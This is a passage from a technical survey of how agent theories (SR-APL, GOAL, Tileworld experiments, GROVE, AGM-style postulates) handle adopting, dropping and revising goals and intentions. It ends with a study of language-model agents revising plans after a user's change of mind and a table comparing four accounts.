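The test has to be lenient because a plan may contain subgoals for which the agent has not yet picked a method. The agent therefore intends to carry out each plan "possibly along with other actions". This alone would let the agent procrastinate by doing one harmless but irrelevant thing after another, so SR-APL keeps a separate list of plans in progress and normally takes the agent's next step from it.

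An agent can still get stuck. Suppose a robot has one plan to push a trolley through a door and another to lock the door. If it locks the door first, it cannot continue with either plan, although unlocking the door would solve the problem. A repair rule lets the agent find and add such a missing step.

Khan's general theorems also assume that no outside events occur, which excludes many of the situations in which commitment matters, such as when somebody else locks a door. They establish that the agent never does anything it intends not to do, never adopts a goal whose opposite it already intends, and intends to carry out any plan from which it takes a step. These results guarantee consistency. Khan proves that the agent succeeds in particular examples with blocks, but not in general, and the repair rule can add unnecessary steps. Khan offers SR-APL as a model of rational behaviour against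 which to judge practical languages, rather than as a practical language itself.

### Adopting and dropping goals in GOAL

The language GOAL has simpler rules. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues give each agent a set of beliefs Σ and a set of goals Γ. Each goal must be consistent in itself, and the agent must not already believe it to be true. Anything a goal implies is also a goal if it meets both conditions. An agent can have conflicting goals, such as being at home and being at the movies, because it might achieve them at different times.

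| Action | When the agent can do it | Effect on its goals |
|---|---|---|
| adopt(φ) | φ is consistent, and the agent does not believe φ | adds φ, and whatever φ implies that the agent does not already believe |
| drop(φ) | always | removes every goal that implies φ |
| any other action | its preconditions hold | removes every goal that the agent now believes it has achieved |

The last row expresses a policy called blind commitment. The agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved that goal, unless the program tells it to drop the goal sooner. Even Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent may give up a goal that it believes impossible, but a GOAL robot would keep the goal of entering a permanently locked lab. GOAL also doesn't rank goals, so a better goal does not displace a worse one. The agent has both, and the programmer's rules for selecting actions determine which it works on.

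Dropping a goal removes fewer other goals in GOAL than in Khan's theories. In GOAL, if the robot has the goal of being in the lab with a parcel it does not yet have, it also has the separate goal of having the parcel. If it drops the goal of being in the lab, it keeps the goal of having the parcel. In Khan's theories, it would lose both goals.

Sometimes an agent believes it has achieved a goal and then discovers that it hasn't. De Boer and colleagues describe a shopping agent with the goal of buying two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman. If the agent believes it has bought Dennett's book and then learns that the order failed, it still has the goal of having bought both books, which implies having bought Dennett's. By the definition of Γ, buying Dennett's book should therefore be a goal again. But the rule for updating goals can only remove them, so it leaves the agent in a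 state the definition does not allow.

The remedy is for the agent to work out the implied goals again whenever its beliefs change. This would restore the goal of buying Dennett's book here, but not if the user had entered the two books as separate goals. In that case, the agent would have deleted the goal for Dennett's book when it believed the order had succeeded, and no remaining goal would imply it. Whether the agent tried again would then depend on how the user wrote the shopping list. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep a record of the goals it believed it had achieved.

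### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

None of these theories specifies how often an agent should stop to reconsider. Researchers began testing this around 1990, using a simulation called Tileworld. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world to test whether the best way of deliberating depends on the environment.

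Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld. Holes appear on a grid and later vanish, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they do. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the total points available. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

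Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning was fast, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had vanished or passed up better ones. Slow planning favoured bold agents. Leask reports in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, that agents that immediately abandoned impossible intentions usually beat those that never reconsidered. The most effective strategy was to reconsider only in response to certain changes in the world.

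Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later let the agent decide when to deliberate, using an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The agent should deliberate only if the expected improvement in its next action is worth more than the time spent deliberating. Suppose a minute's thought loses the robot two points and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a change of plan worth ten points. The expected gain is one point, so the robot should carry on with its current plan. As Leask reports, agents that used such estimates were less committed to their intentions in faster-changing worlds. Schut and Wooldridge also varied how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked, but the rate of change had the strongest effect.

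In further work, Schut and colleagues calculated in advance a policy for when to reconsider, by treating the choice between deliberating and acting as a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the world. The calculation can take a very long time, but applying the resulting policy takes little computation. Agents using this policy were more effective and had a steadier level of commitment than those that made estimates as they went along, but their actions cost more overall.

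The 1991 results are now mainly of historical interest. The speeds at which bold agents start to do better than cautious ones, or the reverse, depend on how quickly a particular agent plans, so the numbers do not apply to other systems. The general trade-off does apply to them, because reconsidering helps only when an agent can do it fast enough to use the answer.

These experiments do not show which of Khan's two agents is better. A bold agent ignores a better hole until it finishes its plan, but may then go for it, whereas Khan's committed agent does not keep blocked goals and so cannot return to them. Unlike a bold agent, the committed agent also checks its goals after every event. Bold and cautious agents could follow the same postulates for choosing goals and differ only in how often they apply them. The score also leaves out one of the main reasons for commitment, which is that others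 may rely on the agent, because nobody in Tileworld relies on it to fill a particular hole.

### Comparing whole courses of action

Leask's thesis covers when an agent should revise its intentions and how it should choose new ones. One example is a Mars rover that has to collect rocks and put them in a bin.

| What happens | What the rover should do |
|---|---|
| It notices an interesting new rock. | Consider whether it can collect the rock as well, or whether to collect it in place of another. |
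| The rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder. | Abandon the intention to collect it. |
| A rock falls into the bin by accident. | Abandon the intention to put it there, since it is there already. |
| Another rock falls on the ground. | Pick it up and put it in the bin, if possible. |

Only the first event raises the dispute over whether to switch goals or stay. Leask's model, GROVE, handles it by comparing whole courses of action. It starts with the plans that could achieve each goal and the subgoals each plan requires. It combines the steps of these plans in every possible order, discards the combinations the agent could not carry out, and selects one that the agent prefers at least as much as any other.

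When an agent compares its current goal with a new one, it takes its progress into account. A rover that has nearly reached one rock has less left to do to reach it than to reach a new one, which may be reason enough to continue. But Leask holds that the agent should abandon even a half-finished intention if it prefers a conflicting alternative to the progress it has made.

This approach needs more information than Khan's agents have. Their list ranks the goals but does not show how much better one is than another, so the agents cannot judge whether a switch is worth the work it would waste. Both follow a fixed policy instead.

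GROVE may also have to compare an enormous number of possible courses of action. Two ten-step plans can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion. Leask therefore proposes a bounded version that examines only a sample. He also gives conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course of action.

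## Whether the rules of belief revision suit goals

Khan and Lespérance ended their 2010 paper by suggesting identifying a set of postulates for goal change and examining how they differ from those for belief change. Khan repeated the suggestion in 2018, adding that most people should be able to agree on the set. The four accounts do not share such a set, and they disagree about a few constraints, most of which seem reasonable when applied to beliefs.

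### Whether an agent must want the side effects

AGM's closure postulate requires an agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs. The same requirement is harder to accept for goals. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this will hurt, does not seem to intend the pain. Yet in Cohen and Levesque's theory she counts as choosing the pain, because every world she chooses must be one she believes possible.

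Rao and Georgeff block this inference by reversing the requirement. Each world in their logic is a tree of possible futures that branches wherever the agent has a choice. For every tree the agent believes possible, she must have a goal tree made up of some of its branches, so she always believes that she can achieve her goals. But she may also have goal trees that don't match any tree she believes possible.

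Suppose the patient considers just one tree possible, and every branch of it with a filling also includes pain. One of her goal trees keeps only those branches. Another has a branch on which the dentist fills the tooth and the patient feels no pain. The dentist fills the tooth in both goal trees, but the patient is in pain in only one. Since a goal must be true in all the goal trees, the filling is a goal and the pain is not. Rao and Georgeff treat intentions the same way.

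Their conditions allow for this patient, but they also allow for one whose only goal tree is the painful one and who therefore does have pain as a goal. It is also unclear what the painless tree represents, since the first patient considers it impossible. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff describe a trade-off between solving side-effect problems and capturing Bratman's principle that intentions may go beyond beliefs but not contradict them. They conclude that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the principle faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Their own logic solves all of these problems but captures only a weak form of the principle.

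Khan and Lespérance keep realism. They prove that anything an agent knows to be inevitable is one of its chosen goals, and they defend this by saying that such goals merely hold in the worlds the agent intends to bring about. The goals an agent actively pursues are its primary chosen goals. A dental patient can have fixed teeth as a primary chosen goal without having pain as one, even if the patient knows that getting teeth fixed always involves pain.

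This works for much the same reason as the painless goal tree. To determine what the patient wants at a given level, the theory considers every path with the right history on which her teeth get fixed, including paths she knows cannot happen. The result therefore depends on how the axioms describe the pain. If fillings hurt because the clinic has run out of anaesthetic, there are other paths on which it has some, and pain is not a primary goal. But if the successor state axiom for pain makes every filling painful, there is no path with a painless filling, and pain becomes a primary goal. Khan's claim that primary chosen goals are free of side effects is therefore too strong.

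*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) is more permissive. It allows an agent who believes that Madrid is in Spain to convert the goal of going to Madrid into the goal of going to Spain. This sounds more natural than wanting the pain of a filling, but being in Spain is probably just a consequence of the traveller's goal, as the pain is of the patient's. The patient would not ask for another filling if the first turned out to be painless, and the traveller would not fly to Seville just to be in Spain if the airline cancelled all flights to Madrid.

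Both side effects still matter for planning. The patient should not book a singing lesson for straight after her appointment, and the traveller may need a Spanish visa. An agent seems to need two sets of goals. One contains everything it expects its choices to bring about, and it uses this set to rule out conflicting plans. The other contains only what it is trying to achieve, and it uses this set to judge whether it has succeeded or should try again. AGM's closure postulate suits only the first set.

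### When wanting either means wanting both

Dubois, Lorini and Prade argue in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change* that closure for desires should run in the opposite direction. If a guest would be satisfied with coffee or tea, she should be satisfied with coffee. They use "desire" to mean finding something satisfactory or having a taste for it, before any decision to pursue it. In this sense, desiring "coffee or tea" amounts to desiring coffee and desiring tea. By contrast, someone can believe that a cup contains coffee or tea without believing that it contains coffee.

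Ordinary closure gives strange results for goals and desires. If a robot has the goal of delivering a parcel, it also has the goal of delivering the parcel or dropping it in a canal. This does not follow under reversed closure, because dropping the parcel in a canal would not satisfy the robot's original goal. But reversed closure also gives strange results. Someone who desires coffee then desires every situation in which she has coffee, including one where it is full of salt. Dubois and colleagues discuss a similar case, a man who likes wine with his cheese but not when the wine is corked, and leave such exceptions out of their theory.

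Each new belief rules out some worlds, while each new desire adds worlds that the agent would be happy with. An agent that believes both p and not-p has no possible worlds left, whereas an agent that desires both finds every world satisfactory, so its desires no longer help it choose. Desire revision is meant to prevent this. Dubois and colleagues keep the success postulate but replace the consistency postulate with a requirement that the agent never come to desire everything, unless the new desire already covers everything. They also replace the two supplementary AGM postulates about conjunctions with postulates about disjunctions.

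Conflicts between desires are therefore rarer than conflicts between goals. The robot can desire to be in the lab at three and also desire to be in the lobby at three, provided there is somewhere it does not desire to be, such as the corridor. The two desires conflict only when the robot has to select a goal.

The ranking behind the postulates changes too. In belief revision, an agent holds on to "p and q" only as firmly as to whichever of the two it would give up more readily. For desires, it is "p or q" that takes the strength of the weaker part. Let δ(w) be the desirability of world w, from 0 to 1, with at least one world at 0. The strength of a desire for φ is then:

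Δ(φ) = min{δ(w) : φ is true in w}

It follows that Δ(φ ∨ ψ) = min(Δ(φ), Δ(ψ)). Dubois and colleagues prove that measures of this kind are the only numerical ones that agree with their axioms for ranking desires.

To add a new desire φ at full strength, the agent gives every world where φ is true a desirability of 1. It then reduces the least desirable of the other worlds to 0. For example, suppose a woman desires music this evening with strength 0.8 and an evening out with strength 0.4. The desirability of each possible evening is the strength of the strongest desire it satisfies. She then develops a desire of strength 1 to stay in.

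| Evening | At first | If she only adds the new desire | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| out, with music | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| out, no music | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| in, with music | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| in, no music | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If she only added the desire, she would find every possible evening desirable to a degree of at least 0.4. Revision instead removes the desirability of going out without music. She no longer desires an evening out for its own sake, but she still desires music with strength 0.8.

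The result is less sensible if the two original strengths are swapped. With the evening out at 0.8 and music at 0.4, evenings out with and without music both start at 0.8. Since that is the lowest level among evenings out, both fall to 0. Her desire for music also disappears, because she now finds an evening out with music worthless. But music played no part in the conflict, and she could have gone on desiring it wherever she spent the evening. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that revision "drowns" weaker desires in this way, and their rule for revising beliefs has the same effect.

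The two rules share this fault because they are mathematically the same. Replacing each δ(w) with 1 − δ(w) turns a desire revision into a belief revision. The same kind of mathematics therefore works for desires in this sense, although the AGM postulates have to be read differently.

Dubois and colleagues do not extend their argument to goals. They describe someone who loves sushi but orders another dish after hearing that the fish may not be fresh, which changes her intention but not her desire. They say that having two goals should amount to having their conjunction as a goal, so they expect goal revision to be quite similar to belief revision. They also use "desire" differently from Khan and Lespérance, who apply the word to stored goals that obey ordinary closure, so an agent that stores "coffee" at some level also has "coffee or tea" at that level.

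### Adding a goal and taking it back

If Ana asks the robot to charge its battery and cancels a minute later, the robot should presumably want what it wanted before she spoke. The AGM postulates do not guarantee this. Recovery concerns the opposite order, in which the agent removes an item and then puts it back. Here is what can happen if a robot that could also water the plants treats its goals as AGM treats beliefs:

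| Step | Paths the robot wants afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with no goals | both tasks, charging only, watering only, neither |
| Add "charge" | both tasks, charging only |
| Contract by "charge" | both tasks, charging only, watering only |

The contraction must add at least one path where the robot does not charge, and the robot may rank highest the one where it waters the plants. This satisfies recovery, since adding "charge" again would remove exactly that path. But the robot now has the goal of charging or watering, which it did not have at the start. The 2005 request axioms left the robot with the same unwanted goal after two requests and two cancellations.

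A better ranking would help in this case but not in general. Suppose a second robot starts with the goal of charging or watering, and Ana asks it to charge too. The two robots now have the same goals. If contraction depends only on an agent's present goals, both robots will still have the same goals after she cancels the request, so at least one of them will not return to its original goals. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, describes the AGM operations as black boxes, meaning that the postulates specify how they behave but not how they work. To undo a change reliably, such an operation needs some record of what came before the change. A ranking could contain that record, but the postulates do not require it to.

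Shapiro and colleagues keep a history of requests, and consider their method simpler than most approaches to belief revision. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) offers a vocabulary for keeping fuller records. In one of its examples, a student learns that he has failed an exam, and forms a new belief, a desire to retake the exam and a new plan. Each state of mind has a date, so one can reconstruct what he believed and intended at any earlier time.

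Khan and Lespérance's optimizing agent can undo an adoption without a history, although they do not state this as a theorem. Adopting φ only moves the goals below it down the list, so if the agent immediately drops φ, the displaced goals can become active again. Dropping φ should not remove any older goal, because the agent could adopt φ only if no level already implied it. The exceptions are goals about what happens next, which the actions of adopting and dropping φ can disturb.

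However, recovery fails in their theory. Suppose the robot's goal is to be in the lab at three with a parcel. If it drops "in the lab at three" and then adopts that goal again, it goes to the lab without the parcel. An AGM contraction would have kept the condition "if I am in the lab at three, I have the parcel", so adopting the lab goal again would also have restored the goal of having the parcel.

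Whether the robot should regain the goal of bringing the parcel depends on why Ana wants the robot in the lab. If she cancelled by mistake, she will expect it to bring the parcel, but if she needs the robot there for a different meeting, the parcel may be useless. The counterexample about Cleopatra's children makes a similar point about beliefs. Restoring an agent's goals after an immediate cancellation therefore looks like a better general postulate for goals than recovery.

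### When two goals tie

An agent with no reason to prefer either of two conflicting beliefs can give up both and suspend judgement. A robot that gave up both goals in a tie between the lab and the lobby might wait in the corridor until after three, which would help neither Ana nor Ben. The handling of ties may be the clearest difference between revising beliefs and revising goals.

Khan and Lespérance avoid the problem by ranking all goals in a strict order. They object that a partial ranking, like the one in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, does not specify what a rational agent should do when two equally important goals become inconsistent. The agent then needs more information to settle on a single set of goals. They make a similar objection to postulate I2, which requires the agent to like its goals at least as much as any other feasible set of its desires. If the ranking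 is partial, there may be several sets, none better than the others.

This objection covers both indifference and incomparability. If the robot likes the lab and the lobby equally, either choice satisfies I2. The postulate becomes unusable only if the robot cannot compare the two. A total ranking would prevent this, even if it allowed ties, as long as it covered sets of desires as well as single ones.

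A strict order also has the drawback that somebody must rank every pair of goals, including two trivial errands for two people of equal standing. Whichever errand happens to be ranked first will then win every time the two conflict. The alternative is to accept several equally good results. The operator for group intentions, for instance, returns every equally good repair. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) let the agent pick one of several equally good sets of intentions, and call an intention "strongly intended" if it belongs to all of those sets.

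Governatori and colleagues handle ties more cautiously. In their example, one of Alice's rules ranks her options for Saturday, with visiting John first, visiting her parents second and watching a movie third. Another rule is that she should not visit John when he is ill, or should at least keep the visit short. John is ill, and if Alice cannot decide which rule matters more, she adopts no goal from either, not even visiting her parents, although that would satisfy both rules reasonably well.

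Keeping several results open is useful while the agent still has time to choose. If one corridor leads to both rooms, the robot can set off before choosing between them, but it has to choose when it reaches the fork. Khan and Lespérance's objection therefore applies to a complete theory of what the agent does, but it is weaker against a theory of revision that passes the remaining options to a planner.

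### What counts as the smallest change

AGM's theory aims to preserve as many of the agent's beliefs as possible. With goals it is less obvious what to preserve, because they differ in value. Grant and colleagues address this by giving the agent a value for every set of its desires and a cost for every set of its actions. An intention consists of an action and the result that it should achieve. The agent is rational if it meets five conditions:

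- A1: its beliefs are consistent;
- A2: it believes that it can carry out each intended action and that the action will have the intended result;
- A3: the results it intends are consistent with one another;
- A4: it does not believe that any of those results is true already;
- A5: no other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a greater benefit.

The benefit is the value of the desires that the intentions would satisfy, minus the cost of the actions. Grant and colleagues then give postulates for each kind of change:

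| Change | What else the postulates specify |
|---|---|
| Add or remove a belief | The agent revises or contracts its beliefs by an AGM operation. Its desires, values and costs stay the same. |
| Add a desire | The agent needs a value for every set of desires that includes the new one. |
| Remove a desire | The values of the remaining sets stay the same. |
| Add an intention | The agent adopts it if this costs no benefit. Otherwise, the person making the request can have the agent change its beliefs, costs or desires until the intention is rational. |
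| Remove an intention | The agent switches to an equally good set without it, or stops believing that the action would work. |

After any of these changes, the agent must again meet all five conditions. If several sets of intentions would allow this, the agent chooses the one that shares the most intentions with its old set. If there is still a tie, it chooses the one with the fewest intentions.

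The paper's main example is a man in Paris who wants to be in London, have a good meal and not be hungry. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, eat well there and fly. Then a friend in London promises to take him to a fine restaurant. The table shows the benefit of four plans, calculated from the paper's values and costs.

| Plan | Before the invitation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 1100 − 590 = 510 | 1100 − 590 = 510 |
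| bus, takeaway food, flight | 1035 − 540 = 495 | 1100 − 540 = 560 |
| bus, meal at home, flight | 1035 − 540 = 495 | 1100 − 540 = 560 |
| bus, flight | 1000 − 520 = 480 | 1060 − 520 = 540 |

After the invitation, he could still carry out his original plan, but two other plans are worth 50 more, so he has to give up the taxi and the airport meal. Each of these two plans contains three intentions and shares only the flight with the original. The rule about the smallest change therefore does not decide between them, and he can pick either.

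In this theory, the size of a change matters only when benefits are equal. The agent would replace ten intentions at once with a plan worth one unit more, so it is no more committed than Khan and Lespérance's optimizing agent. Grant and colleagues want changes to be small mainly because this makes an agent easier for others to predict. If so, a promise that three people rely on should count for more than one that nobody knows about, but a simple count gives them equal weight.

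Grant and colleagues' postulates for commands can also distort the agent's values. Suppose the traveller's boss tells him to phone a customer to set up a meeting, which satisfies none of his existing desires. To make the call rational, he adds a desire for the meeting and values it at 1100, as much as all his other desires together. If he later had to choose between the meeting and the trip to London, he would give up London. Grant and colleagues say that the figure is arbitrary and that any value would do if it made the intention rational. But whatever value he adopts will also affect later decisions unrelated to the boss's request.

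In this theory, undoing a change restores the agent's benefit but not always its plans. Grant and colleagues prove that adding a desire and then removing it leaves the benefit as it was. They prove the same for an intention that the agent can add and remove without changing anything else. Suppose the traveller plans to buy takeaway food, and his wife asks him to eat at home, which is equally good. If she withdraws her request, he may go back to his takeaway plan. But if a neighbour's sandwich would be just as good, he may choose that instead, because either option lets him keep the bus and the flight in his plans.

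Different measures of change can favour different goals. Suppose an agent intends to keep an appointment worth 10 and run two errands worth 1 each, and a new commitment leaves time for either the appointment or both errands. The costs are the same, and the appointment ranks highest.

| Rule for what to keep | Result |
|---|---|
| Give up nothing that could have stayed (postulate P5) | either the appointment or the errands |
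| Keep as many intentions as possible | the errands |
| Keep the highest-ranked intentions first | the appointment |
| Maximize benefit, then keep as many as possible | the appointment |

With twelve errands instead of two, the last two rules would give different results. The ranking would still favor the appointment, but the errands would now have the greater benefit. P5 may be the best candidate for a general postulate because it is the weakest requirement and avoids pointless losses under any of these measures of importance. A designer would then have to choose a measure that fits the agent's work. Comparing benefits is also computationally hard. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

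Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, measures change by the cost of the resulting plan. The agents are language models that have finished part of a task when the user asks for something different. The postulates, adapted from AGM's, require the new plan to satisfy the new request, reuse only results that are still valid, leave unaffected parts alone, contain no contradictions, and cost no more than any other plan that satisfies the request.

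For example, suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the remaining ones by rating. The user then says she would rather be near the airport. Her rating requirement has not changed, but the agent has to redo the rating filter because it used the wrong list of hotels. Chowdhury proves that an agent cannot always decide correctly whether to keep a step's result by checking only whether the user has changed that step's own requirement. The check gives the same answer whether or not the earlier step is still valid, so the agent will sometimes use outdated information if it keeps the result and sometimes discard valid work if it doesn't.

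An experiment with 188 artificial tasks supports Khan's argument that an agent needs to know which of its goals depend on which others. When GPT-4o judged each step separately, it recovered only 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 outdated results. When it only classified the user's change and a program traced the consequences, it recovered all the savings and reused no outdated results. Two other models also recovered all the savings this way. All three models are old, and the changes of mind came from templates rather than real users. Chowdhury proves that the method satisfies the postulates if the agent classifies the change correctly and has recorded every dependency, but does not claim a representation theorem.

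### How the four accounts compare

The table compares Shapiro and colleagues' 2005 account of requests, Khan and Lespérance's optimizing agent, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's rules, and the 2020 theory of intentions by van Zee and colleagues. "Proved" includes constraints that follow directly from an account's definitions or are part of its representation theorem. "Conditional" means that the constraint holds only in some cases, or that the account imposes it without a proof that all its postulates can hold together.

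| Constraint | Requests | Priority order | Rules | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals are consistent. | Fails when the agent learns that a goal is impossible | Conditional: needs finitely many goals | Conditional: imposed by I1 | Proved for consistent beliefs |
| Known side effects are not goals. | Fails | Conditional: applies to primary goals, and not to effects built into the axioms | Proved in the 2010 version | Proved: they are only weak beliefs |
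| The agent adopts every new goal. | Conditional: no conflict with an existing goal | Conditional: always stored, but chosen only if higher goals allow | Conditional: depends on preference | Conditional: must be achievable by itself |
| Adding a goal and then removing it changes nothing. | Conditional: no other requests or cancellations in between | Conditional: the agent drops the goal straight away, and no other goal concerns what happens next | Not studied | Not studied: no operation for removal |
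| Removing a goal and then adding it back changes nothing. | Not studied | Fails | Not studied | Not studied: no operation for removal |
| A goal can return when an obstacle disappears. | Fails | Conditional: no higher goal in the way | Conditional: a rule must still support it | Fails because of P4 |
| Equally important goals lead to a single result. | Proved: the earlier request wins | Conditional: the strict order rules out ties | Fails: I4 and I5 contradict each other | Conditional: a selection function must choose |
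| The agent gives up no goal that it could have kept. | Proved for new requests | Fails when a higher goal becomes possible | Not studied | Proved: this is P5 |
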